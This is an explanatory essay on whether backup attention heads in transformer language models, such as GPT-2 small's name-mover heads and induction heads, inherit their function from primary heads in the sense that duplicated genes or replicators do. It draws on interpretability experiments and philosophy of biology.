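# Whether Functional Redundancy Without Copying Counts as Heredity or Replication: The Case of Backup Heads in Neural Networks

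## What are backup heads, and why are they compared with duplicated genes?

A backup head is a component of a trained language model that contributes little to a particular task until an experimenter switches off the components that normally perform it, and then contributes more. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the set of backup heads that researchers have studied most. Backup heads are compared with duplicated genes because an organism can sometimes lose a gene with little harm when its genome holds a duplicate that compensates. This similarity can lead people to describe networks in terms of copies, inheritance and competing variants. However, unlike a duplicated gene, a backup head is not clearly a copy of anything.

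### Heads, layers and the running sum

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million adjustable numbers that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in this model. No layer replaces a token's list. Each layer computes something and adds the result, so the list works as a running sum, which specialists call the residual stream. If $z^{l}$ stands for the list at one position after layer $l$, then

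$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ the output of a second block, the MLP, which processes each position separately.

The attention term $a^{l}$ is the total output of the layer's attention heads. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, working in parallel, and 144 in all. An attention head moves information from some positions in a text to others. Each head has its own weights (adjustable numbers), arranged in four matrices. Two determine how strongly the head draws on, or "attends to", each earlier position, and the other two determine what it carries over and adds to the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

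Because every head adds to the same sum, several heads can raise the score of the same word. A head in a late layer can also respond to what earlier layers have added, but the twelve heads within a layer cannot respond to each other because they all work from the same input.

The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. The model predicts the next token across a batch of text, and a single number, the loss $L$, measures how badly the predictions missed. Calculus then gives, for each weight $w$, the rate at which $L$ would change if that weight alone changed slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

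$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Practical versions of the rule add refinements, but the outline holds. All 144 heads change at the same moment, and all the changes come from the same $L$, a shared error signal. The heads do not receive identical updates, because the derivative depends on where a head sits and what it already contributes. Still, nothing in the rule takes the weights of one head and puts them into another.

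To find out what a trained head does, researchers ablate it. They run the model, replace the head's output with something uninformative, and see what happens to the prediction. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the way neuroscientists silence a patch of brain tissue to learn what it does. The replacement can be a row of zeros, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated text, and the choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues used averages because zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output as a constant. Ablation happens while the model runs and doesn't change the remaining weights, so any recovery that follows is not new learning.

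### The name-completion circuit

Most readers would complete the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to ..." with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The usual measure for this task is the logit difference, the gap between the two names' logits, which averaged 3.56.

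Wang and colleagues traced the answer back through the model and identified 26 heads that are mainly responsible for it. Roughly, some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass that information to the final position and steer attention away from the repeated name. Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers then pick up the remaining name and add it to the running sum. These three are the primary heads for this job, and Wang and colleagues called them "name mover heads." They tested the label fairly directly by simulating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name mover heads, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

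(The literature often describes this as copying, and the word can mislead. A name mover copies a *name* from one place in a text to another. That is a different matter from one head being a copy of another head.)

To make sure they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. They then identified the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the ablated model's output and named them "backup name mover heads".

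The name "backup" describes what a head does after an ablation, not where the head came from. The eight backup heads also differ from one another. In the intact model, four behave much like the primary heads, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ran the model on ordinary text and saw some of the supposed backups moving names even when nothing was ablated.

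Wang and colleagues wrote that each type of head in the circuit "has many copies". In context, this means only that several heads do similar things, and a footnote adds that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant modules. They thought redundancy was more likely to appear when studying a single narrow task, as they did. Their casual use of "copies" still illustrates the problem, because the word suggests that heads with similar functions share an origin, without any evidence about their origin.

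Partial recovery after ablation, without further training, is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter model and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. This ruled out the 2022 guess that dropout was the cause.

GPT-2 small is tiny compared with the models of 2026, but its name-completion circuit is still the standard test case. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use its eight documented backup heads to check a new method of finding such heads. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, repeats the ablation of the three primary heads and finds that the logit difference rises slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is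 a Dose*, use the same circuit to test their argument that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposition already present before the ablation. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same size that share one training recipe but differ in their random seeds.

### How a gene gets a duplicate

A gene is a stretch of DNA that encodes a product, usually a protein. In *Gene Duplication*, Hurles (2004) reviews how a genome comes to hold two copies of the same gene.

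Unequal crossing over is one way genes get duplicated. When the body makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes line up and exchange segments. If they are misaligned, the exchange is uneven, and one chromosome can end up with two copies of a gene while its partner has none. Misalignment is most likely where similar sequences recur along the chromosome, and the human genome has many of these. One type, the *Alu* element, is about 300 letters long, occurs roughly a million times and makes up around a tenth of the genome.

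Genes can also be duplicated through RNA. To use a gene, a cell first transcribes it into RNA and cuts out the introns, the stretches that do not code for protein. Occasionally an enzyme copies the finished RNA back into DNA, which ends up at a random place in the genome. A duplicate made this way can be recognised because it has no introns and ends in the tail of repeated A's typical of finished RNA. It also lacks the neighbouring sequences that switched the original on, so it seldom works.

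The most drastic form of gene duplication copies the entire genome, so every gene gains a duplicate at once. This is rare in animals because it disrupts the faithful transmission of the genome from one generation to the next.

In all of these cases existing DNA is the template for the new DNA, either directly or through RNA. Both genes therefore descend from one sequence, and biologists call such genes paralogs. They usually recognise paralogs by comparing sequences, because common descent leaves a resemblance that lasts a long time even as mutations accumulate.

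New gene duplicates are redundant, and most do not last. Mutations can disable one gene of the pair without harm as long as the other still works. Hurles gives a typical window of about four million years before decay becomes the most likely outcome. Some duplicates survive by acquiring a new function. In other pairs, the genes divide the original functions between them, so the organism needs both.

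While the functions of two duplicated genes still overlap, one gene can mask the loss of the other. Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, describe the usual evidence from cancer cells, which often survive the loss of either gene alone but die when they lose both. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality. In some pairs, the surviving gene also compensates by increasing its output. Venkatesh and colleagues disabled individual genes in a human cell line and tested 46 pairs, chosen partly because compensation seemed likely. In 14 of them, the partner's protein became more abundant. In their broader survey of tumours, the partner's protein rose in about 12% of the associations tested and fell in about 10%.

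The closest genetic parallel to a backup head may be a pair of yeast enzymes, Hst1p and Sir2p, that Hickman and Rusche (2007) examined in *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness*. Their genes are paralogs, but the enzymes do different work in a normal cell. Hst1p helps keep a group of genes switched off, and Sir2p does so only when Hst1p is missing.

The typical duplicate gene, however, is not a ready substitute for its partner. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, disabled both members of 678 human gene pairs and found compensation in 42 of them, or 6.2%.

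### What the two cases share, and what they do not

The comparison is supported by the fact that the two fields use nearly the same test for compensation. Shen and colleagues count a pair of genes as compensating when disabling both does more damage than the sum of the two separate losses. Gong and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where ablating the primary heads together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. In both cases, the excess damage is a sign that one part can compensate for the loss of another.

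The fact that a duplicated gene or an attention head can act as a backup doesn't show that it exists for that purpose. According to *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells*, the ability to mask a harmful mutation is seldom a large enough advantage by itself for natural selection to preserve both genes after a duplication. McGrath and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for networks, because self-repair protects a model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use.

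The double-loss test measures overlap in function, which can arise in more than one way. A pair of paralogs began as a single gene, and a physical process made a second gene from it. GPT-2 small had 144 heads from the first step of training to the last, and none of them was made from another. Duplicated genes start almost identical and then diverge, while heads start as different sets of random numbers and some of them come to do similar things.

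In biology, too, unrelated genes sometimes evolve the same function independently. A broader term, degeneracy, covers any case where structurally different parts can do the same job. *Degeneracy* (2009) distinguishes this from strict redundancy, in which identical parts have identical functions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) draws on degeneracy for a biological parallel to redundancy in transformers. Degeneracy seems the better fit for the eight backup heads because they are so varied, and it requires no common ancestor.

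The looser parallel does not settle which biological terms, if any, describe what happens in the network. When the primary heads are gone and the answer is still "Mary", the other heads may seem to have inherited the job. Several heads of one type in one model may look like the result of reproduction. If many heads could do a job but a few end up doing most of it, they might have competed for it during training. Each of these terms has conditions in biology that backup heads may not meet, in which case they are simply part of a robust design. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* lists gene duplication as one of two ways in which a cell can withstand the loss of a gene. The other is to spread related functions over alternate pathways, like the branches of a parallel electrical circuit, where current still flows through one branch when another breaks, although neither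 branch is descended from the other.

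## What must happen for something to be copied, reproduced or inherited?

Biologists and philosophers have set very different conditions for copying, reproduction and heredity. The strictest require a thing to pass on its structure almost unchanged through many rounds of copying. The loosest require only that offspring resemble their own parents slightly more than they resemble the rest of the parents' generation. These writers mostly wanted to know what a population needs to evolve by natural selection, but they applied their definitions widely, to viruses, animal burrows, birdsong and photocopies, and little in the definitions restricts them to living things.

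### Replicators

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a more general term than "gene", and later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". That definition is very broad on its own, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins also gave replicators three basic properties: longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity.

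Longevity here means that a gene's sequence lasts through an unbroken line of copies, not that a particular object lasts a long time. The physical gene loses half of its material every time the cell copies its DNA, because each new double strand consists of one old strand and one new one. Fecundity is the capacity to give rise to many copies, and fidelity means that the copies contain few errors.

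Dawkins concluded that genes are replicators and organisms are not. Sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes, so the parent's overall structure doesn't survive into the next generation. Organisms also generally fail to pass on changes in their structure. A dog that loses a leg still has four-legged puppies, whereas a mutated gene produces copies that carry the mutation. Dawkins denied that even asexual organisms are replicators. Godfrey-Smith (2000) points out in *The Replicator in Retrospect* that the philosopher David Hull did count some whole organisms as replicators. Hull required only that an entity pass on its structure "largely intact". He paired the replicator with the interactor, the entity whose dealings with its environment cause some replicators to spread faster than others.

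Neither Dawkins nor Hull explained in much detail what makes one thing a copy of another, but Sterelny, Smith and Dickison tried to in 1996. On their account, a copy must come from a process whose biological function is to conserve function. Roughly, natural selection must have favoured the process because its products work like the originals. The copies must also give rise to further copies. DNA replication fits this description, and so do some non-genetic processes, such as a young bird learning its song.

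The point of bringing in function is to stop the category from becoming too broad. Thumbs reappear in every human generation, and a parent's thumbs play some small part in the long chain of events that leads to a child's thumbs, but few people would want to call a thumb a replicator. Godfrey-Smith agreed about thumbs but thought that function was the wrong way to exclude them. Specialised copying machinery must itself have evolved, out of situations in which copying happened only haphazardly. If evolution needs replicators, and replicators need a history of natural selection, neither could ever have started. (Sterelny replied that evolution in its earliest stages did not need replicators.)

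The function requirement would also rule out attention heads too quickly. Nobody designed gradient descent to copy one head into another, so heads would fail the requirement regardless of what had passed between them.

Godfrey-Smith's own definition is simpler. A thing $Y$ is a replicate of $X$ if:

1. $X$ and $Y$ are similar in the relevant respects, and
2. $X$ helped to cause the production of $Y$, in a way that accounts for the similarity.

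The second condition separates copying from coincidence and from shared causes. Two pages from the same printer may be identical, but neither is a replicate of the other, since each would look the same if the other had never existed. A photocopy is a replicate of the original page because the marks on that page determine the marks on the copy, even though the photocopier makes it. Similarly, the cell's machinery makes new DNA, using the old DNA as a template. Godfrey-Smith suggests that "replicatee" is often a more suitable word than "replicator".

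A head could therefore count as a replicate of another head even if the training program does all the adjusting, as long as the program takes the new head's function from the old one.

Copying can also be indirect. Godfrey-Smith imagines an organism whose DNA makes proteins and then breaks down. At the end of its life cycle, the organism makes new DNA by translating the proteins back into DNA. The new DNA is still a replicate of the old because its sequence came from the old DNA, even though proteins, which look nothing like DNA, carried that sequence for most of the organism's life. Real birdsong is also copied indirectly, from sound waves to structures in a young bird's brain and back to sound waves.

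But as more factors contribute to a resemblance, and more of them could have disrupted it, it becomes less true that any one earlier thing is responsible. In the extreme case, nothing in the system is a replicator, and one can say only that the causes together somehow carry differences forward. Godfrey-Smith thinks much of human culture is like this.

Similarity is the weaker of the two conditions because it depends on how closely one looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general problem for replication, since no two objects are identical in fine enough detail, while a parent and its offspring can look like copies under a coarse description. Several heads in GPT-2 small are likewise similar when described as "heads that move names", although their weights differ. Sharing that description does not make one head the cause of another.

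### Heredity without faithful copies

Evolution by natural selection may not need replicators. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. Fitness is heritable when parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

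Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open. A population would evolve whether the correlation in fitness between parents and offspring came from genes, from other material in the cell or from culture, and the correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Discussions of heredity often concern a trait such as size instead of fitness. The usual measure is heritability, written $h^2$, which is the slope of the line relating the average trait of offspring to the trait of their parents. If the slope is 1, a difference between parents reappears in full, on average, among their offspring. If it is 0, the parents' trait doesn't help predict the offspring's.

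The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example of a population with low heritability. One parent has size 0.75 and produces three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. Another has size 1 and produces four, two of size 0.8 and two of size 1. The averages are 0.85 and 0.9, so

$$h^2 = \frac{0.90 - 0.85}{1.00 - 0.75} = \frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.2$$

Only two of the seven offspring match their parent, but the average size in the population still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879. This tiny rise comes from selection. If both parents had produced the same number of offspring, and the average size of each parent's offspring were unchanged, the population average would have stayed at exactly 0.875. With perfect copying, it would have reached about 0.893. Selection therefore moved the average a fifth as far as it would have with perfect copying, as a heritability of 0.2 implies.

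Heritability can be perfect even without faithful copying. In a second version of the example, the smaller parent has offspring of sizes 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the larger has two of size 0.75 and two of size 1.25. Each group's average equals its parent's size, so the slope is 1, even though none of the larger parent's offspring is the same size as the parent.

Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, partially defends the stricter view. When offspring differ from their parents, something other than selection has introduced the difference, and Bourrat classes it as a form of mutation. Change in such a population therefore combines selection and mutation, and only perfect inheritance would give selection alone. Bourrat doesn't deny that selection operates in such populations, so on either view, imperfect inheritance doesn't rule selection out.

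Lewontin's conditions still require parents. One cannot calculate the slope without matching each offspring with its own parent. Having no such pairs is therefore different from having low heritability, which is a fact about parents and offspring.

According to the view of the origin of life that prevailed in 1970, the first large organic molecules formed through chemical reactions in which existing large molecules supplied no information. Lewontin concluded that there was no reproduction or heredity at that stage, and so no possibility of natural selection. By contrast, Spiegelman and colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of RNA building blocks and an enzyme that copied existing molecules. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes, and some of the resulting mutants multiplied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a substance that interfered with copying, the original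 type doubled in 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant in 2.0. Either process could fill a flask with similar molecules, but molecules got their sequences from other molecules only in Spiegelman's experiments.

Read literally, Lewontin's conditions also allow a correlation between parents and offspring that comes entirely from shared surroundings, as when seedlings grow tall in the same rich soil as their parents. Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate excludes such cases because it requires the parent itself to be responsible for the resemblance.

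### What makes something a parent?

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) begins with a definition of reproduction that is close to common sense. On this definition, reproduction occurs when one or more particular individuals, the parents, play the main causal role in bringing a new individual into existence, and the new individual is of the same kind as its parents, in a broad sense of "kind". This distinguishes reproduction from growth, from the appearance of an individual without definite parents, and from the production of waste or artifacts. Godfrey-Smith says the definition could apply to parts of organisms or to nonbiological things.

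Every part of this definition has difficult cases. A grove of quaking aspens may look like hundreds of separate trees, but they all grew from one connected root system, and some biologists regard the grove as a single individual. Godfrey-Smith rejects counting only genetically new individuals as offspring, because a bacterium that divided without mutating would then not have reproduced, and bacteria clearly evolve. A looser standard for what counts as new is better. Natural selection can act on the new plants that grow from a strawberry plant's runners if they vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass on their differences.

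The requirement that parent and offspring be of the same kind also has to be loose. A familiar fern produces spores that grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants, which look nothing like it. The sex cells of those plants fuse and grow into ferns that look like the first. A process can therefore be reproduction even if resemblance skips a generation.

The sharpest dispute is over the requirement of a causal role. Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, argues that a parent must contribute matter. Some parts of the offspring must once have been parts of the parent, and these parts must give the offspring the capacity to develop, by which Griesemer means the capacity to become able to reproduce. Half of a torn painting contains some of the original canvas, but a photocopy contains none, so Griesemer treats photocopying as mere copying. Griesemer holds that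 in biology "you follow the stuff", and that resemblance matters much less, because winged offspring can have wingless parents.

The argument for this position is that matter passed from parent to offspring can carry working machinery. An egg, for example, already contains much of what it needs to develop. A blueprint is useless unless the recipient can already read it and build from it, just as copying a page requires a photocopier far more complicated than the page. So if a parent passes on only a pattern, something other than that pattern must explain most of the offspring.

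Godfrey-Smith's main counterexample to requiring material overlap between parent and offspring is retroviruses, such as HIV, whose genetic material is RNA. When a retrovirus infects a cell, it causes the cell's DNA to acquire a copy of the viral sequence. The cell later transcribes that copy back into RNA and makes the proteins for new virus particles. Apart from accidental recycling, no part of a new particle was ever part of the old one. Yet each particle has a clear parent, small variations pass reliably from one to the next, and retroviruses evolve. A theory of evolution that required material overlap would have to exclude them.

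Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, in which a parent determines the form of its offspring without supplying the matter. Another example is the LINE transposon, a stretch of DNA that multiplies within a genome through RNA, much as some duplicated genes arise. Its RNA codes for proteins that carry the RNA back to the nucleus and insert a DNA version of it into a chromosome, while the original DNA stays in place.

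According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer replied in 2014 that Godfrey-Smith had read too much into the demand for material overlap, and that the main concern was that parents cause their offspring. This brings the two positions much closer together. Godfrey-Smith accepts that formal reproducers depend on things that reproduce in the ordinary way, as viruses depend on cells. The retrovirus case seems to show that matter need not pass from parent to offspring, so sharing no parts would not by itself prevent one head from being another's offspring.

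*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews that shares its title with the book, contains a still more extreme case. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A computer program shuffles and combines the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg, and a baby called Hal is born. Dennett regards Hal as the couple's biological child, and Godfrey-Smith agrees. They disagree about whether this shows that inheritance is the transmission of information, because Godfrey-Smith thinks the re-creation of structure is what matters. Dennett contrasts Hal with an infant who is genetically identical to him by pure coincidence, and who is therefore not Herb and Alice's child.

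Prions are a more doubtful case. A prion is a misfolded protein that can make other proteins of the same type misfold into its shape. The converted protein gets its new shape from the prion, but the prion did not create it or determine its amino acid sequence. In 2000, Godfrey-Smith listed prions among the oddities that fit the concept of replication well. By 2009 he thought them "very dubious" as a case of reproduction, because a prion seems to reshape something that already exists. The two judgements are compatible if a shape can pass from one thing to another without producing a new individual. Prions are probably the closest biological precedent for attention heads, because training adds no new heads, so one head could at most reshape another.

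Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes reproducers by how much they do for themselves. A bacterium is a simple reproducer, because it uses its own machinery and needs only energy and raw materials from outside. A human being is a collective reproducer, made of cells that can reproduce largely by their own means. Viruses and chromosomes are scaffolded reproducers, which reproduce as part of the reproduction of something larger or because something else reproduces them. A head cannot change its own weights, so if heads reproduced at all, they would presumably be scaffolded, and needing outside machinery would not rule them out as reproducers.

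Godfrey-Smith's view is very permissive. The individuals in a population needn't be organisms, and they can be exact duplicates, contain a mixture of genotypes or remain physically attached to one another, "as long as we know who came from who" and roughly where one individual ends and the next begins. Some philosophers would relax even these conditions. The proposed "reconstitutor", for instance, is a structure that reappears in each generation, whatever the cause, and several authors allow selection among things that merely persist. These proposals widen the theory of selection by giving up the link to a parent, but people ordinarily assert that link when they say that one thing inherited its function from another.

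### Four tests

The criteria above give four questions to ask about any two things, $A$ and $B$. For example, $A$ could be a primary head and $B$ one of its backups.

- **Origin:** would $B$ have the function if $A$ had never existed?
- **Variation:** if $A$ had been different, would $B$ differ in the same direction?
- **Multiplication:** does $A$ add to the number of its kind?
- **Competition:** does $A$'s success cost $B$ offspring?

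The authors differ over which of these matter.

| Account | Origin in a parent | Variation passed on | Multiplication | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawkins, replicator | required | required | required | between versions of one gene |
| Sterelny, Smith and Dickison, replicator | required, through a process that exists to conserve function | implied | a continuing chain of copies | not required |
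| Godfrey-Smith, replicate | required | required | not required | not required |
| Griesemer, reproduction | required, with material overlap | not required | required | not required |
| Godfrey-Smith, reproduction | required | required only for evolution | required | a matter of degree |
| Lewontin, natural selection | parents required, any mechanism of inheritance | a correlation is enough | required | not required |

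If $B$ would have had the function even without $A$, that is good but not conclusive evidence that the function did not come from $A$. Someone who learned a recipe from one aunt might otherwise have learned it from another. If $B$ would not have had the function without $A$, that isn't conclusive evidence that it came from $A$ either. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry once defined a replicator as something that can arise only if a structure of the same kind already exists nearby. Godfrey-Smith objected that this would include the enzymes that cells use to build proteins. A cell needs some of these enzymes to make more, but it builds the new ones according to a gene rather than copying them from the old.

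The variation test deals with both problems. If you mark a page, the mark appears on the photocopy. If you slightly damage one of those enzymes, the cell's later enzymes don't inherit the damage, because the gene is unchanged. And if the first aunt had used twice as much salt, so would her pupil. Passing the variation test is therefore the most direct evidence of copying, although Griesemer could fairly object that reproduction doesn't require resemblance in any particular trait.

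The words "in the same direction" rule out cases like a tree that grows taller because the tree beside it has died. Its height depends on its neighbour, but in the opposite way to how a child's height depends on a parent's. Triggering also fails the test. A spark, for example, sets off a firework without determining its colours.

Reproduction increases the number of things, while in turnover each new thing only replaces one that disappears. Godfrey-Smith notes that some biologists prefer the word "multiplication" to "reproduction" because it implies more than replacement. Copying alone doesn't require an increase. In the imaginary organism that rebuilds its DNA from proteins, the original DNA is gone before the replicate appears. Whether the number increases can also depend on what one counts. A prion increases the number of misfolded proteins but not the total number of proteins, and a network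 could likewise gain heads of a certain type while its total number of heads stayed fixed.

None of these authors makes competition a condition of copying, reproduction or heredity. Lewontin didn't think that even natural selection needs competition in the usual sense of a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, that strain will make up a growing share of the population even though it takes nothing from the other. Godfrey-Smith treats competition as a matter of degree, measured by how much one individual's reproductive success affects another's. Competition is weaker among the cells of an animal's body than it was among their free-living ancestors, except when the cells become cancerous.

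Dawkins gave competition a larger but very specific role. On his view, the true rivals are alleles, alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same position on a chromosome, so that one spreads at the other's expense. A genome may contain several hundred copies of one gene at different positions, and those copies are not rivals in this sense. The two genes in a duplicated pair, which invite the comparison with backup heads, are therefore not rivals either.

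## Do backup heads get their function from the heads they back up?

The origin test is whether a backup head would still have its function if the primary head had never existed. Ablating the primary head in a trained model can't settle this, because the backup has already trained alongside it. The primary head would have to be missing from the first step of training. Nobody appears to have trained GPT-2 small without its name mover heads, but Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head*, ran the equivalent experiment on a much smaller transformer. Every head they tested learned its function without the others.

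### Training each head alone

The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. Its input is a picture of a handwritten character, a label, a picture of a different character, another label, and finally a picture of one of the two characters again. The task is to give that character's label. There are 50 characters and five labels, and the pairing changes at random between sequences, so the model has to look up the answer within the sequence rather than memorise pairs.

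It does this with induction heads, which match something in the text to its earlier occurrence and copy whatever came next. Suppose the sequence is A, 0, B, 1, A. A "previous-token head" in the first layer attends one position back from each label, and so adds to the 0 the information that an A came just before it. An induction head in the second layer matches the final A with that information, attends to the 0 and copies it to the output. (As with the name movers, the thing copied is a piece of the input, not a head.)

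For a while during training, the model guessed between the two labels in its context and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose steeply to 99.99%. All eight heads in the second layer ended up behaving like induction heads to some degree. Head 3 emerged first and became the strongest. Singh and colleagues used no dropout, so dropout can't explain this redundancy, just as it couldn't explain the Hydra effect.

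In the finished model, switching off Head 3 lowered accuracy by about 1%, and switching off any other single head made almost no difference. With Head 3 as the only working head in the second layer, the model was right about 98% of the time. It did about as well with Head 3 off and the other seven on. With only Head 2, it was right 75% of the time. Head 3 is therefore the primary head, and the other seven are roughly its backups.

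Singh and colleagues then retrained the model eight times from the same random starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active throughout training. All eight heads learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network did.

In these runs, no other induction head could have supplied the function. The training signal, the first layer and the head's own starting weights were enough for the head to learn it. This is about as direct as an origin test can be, but it isn't conclusive, because a head that can learn a task by itself might still have got it from Head 3 when the two trained together. Ruling this out requires knowing how the heads affect each other during training.

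The model is also tiny, and a full training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Singh and colleagues repeated their experiments from five sets of random starting weights and got broadly similar results. Heads that learned faster alone also tended to become stronger in the full network, though this correlation was weaker than the others they measured.

### Does one head help another to learn?

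Some evidence suggests that they do. When each head trained alone, Head 3 was the fastest to learn and Head 1 was the third slowest. In the full network, Head 3 still emerged first, but Head 1 emerged second. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of Head 3 may have helped Head 1 emerge earlier.

They then trained pairs of heads, with Head 3 and one other head active each time. The pairs' loss fell almost as early as the full network's, and their loss curves were much closer to the full network's than those of the single heads. But the order in which the pairs learned did not match the order in which heads emerged in the full network. Pairing with Head 3 therefore doesn't seem to be enough to explain why Head 1 came second. Interactions among three or more heads may also matter.

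The pairs were one test of Singh and colleagues' broader "residual heads" hypothesis, which is that later heads learn to deal with the errors Head 3 leaves behind. The results were mixed. Head 3 alone got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong, and the other heads tended to do worse than usual on those sequences, which suggests that the sequences were simply harder. When the experimenters artificially gave every head perfect attention, so that only errors in copying the label remained, Head 3 was relatively weak on two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 almost never got those two wrong. But Head 3 then failed on only 58 sequences, and only Head 1 showed any sign of specialising in them. Singh and colleagues concluded that they could not argue convincingly for or against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, it counts against copying, because a head that specialises in another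 head's mistakes becomes less like that head.

If one induction head helps others learn, it most plausibly does so through the first layer. An induction head can't work until a previous-token head in that layer supplies the information it needs. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads, one of which served at least three induction heads. When they trained Head 3 with the first layer's work already done, the steep part of learning took about 75,000 iterations instead of about 200,000. So once Head 3 has started to improve and training has adjusted the first layer to suit it, other heads may already have much of what they need.

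Help of this kind is not copying. If one cook in a shared kitchen lights the oven, the next cook's bread will be ready sooner, but the next cook's recipe didn't come from the first cook. To show copying, one would need to find that changing the first cook's recipe changes the next cook's bread.

### What if one head had started out different?

This is the variation test, and a small piece of arithmetic shows what to expect from a shared error signal. The example is made up for the purpose and does not come from the literature. Let two units, $a$ and $b$, each be a single number. Their outputs add up, like the outputs of attention heads, and the target is 1. The loss is

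$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b)^2$$

The derivative of $L$ is the same for both units, $-(1-a-b)$, so every training step adds the same amount to each. The gap between $a$ and $b$ therefore never changes, and training stops once they add up to 1. If they start at $a_0$ and $b_0$, the final value of $b$ is

$$b_{\text{end}} = \frac{1 + b_0 - a_0}{2}$$

| Start of $a$ | Start of $b$ | End of $a$ | End of $b$ |
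|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the origin test (last row), unit $b$ learns the entire function without $a$. In the variation test (first two rows), raising the starting value of $a$ by 0.2 lowers the final value of $b$ by 0.1, a slope of −0.5. Heredity needs a positive slope. The slope is negative even if the units learn at different speeds, because when $b$ learns $r$ times as fast as $a$, the slope is $-r/(1+r)$, which is always below zero.

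The loss curves of paired heads are also hard to interpret, because a pair could reduce the loss early without either head speeding up the other. Suppose each step in the example moves each unit by a tenth of the remaining error. Starting from 0.1 and 0, the pair gets within 0.01 of the target in 21 steps, while $b$ alone needs 44. The pair is faster only because both units reduce the same error. Yet $b$ itself grows more slowly in the pair, because $a$ has already removed some of the error that drives its growth.

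Real heads also depend on a shared first layer. We can imitate this by multiplying both units by a third number, $c$, so that the output becomes $c(a+b)$. $c$ starts at 0.1 and learns along with the others, in very small steps. If $a$ also starts at 0.1, $b$ reaches 0.25 in about a quarter less time than when $a$ stays at 0, because $a$ helps to build up $c$. But $b$'s final value still falls as $a$'s starting value rises, from about 0.54 when $a$ starts at 0.1 to about 0.45 when $a$ starts at 0.3. One unit can therefore speed up another's learning and still leave it with a smaller share of the function.

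The arithmetic covers only how much of a job a head does. A head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights and can differ from another head in many other ways, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out that some finer detail passes from one head to another.

### Evidence from larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the one-head-at-a-time experiment in a large language model, where each head would need its own expensive training run. More recent studies are relevant to parts of the result.

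Induction heads are redundant in larger models too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better several models predict a block of random text the second time it appears. Removing a model's five strongest induction heads reduced this gain by between 3.6% and 63.7%. The loss was smallest in two of the larger models, at 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large.

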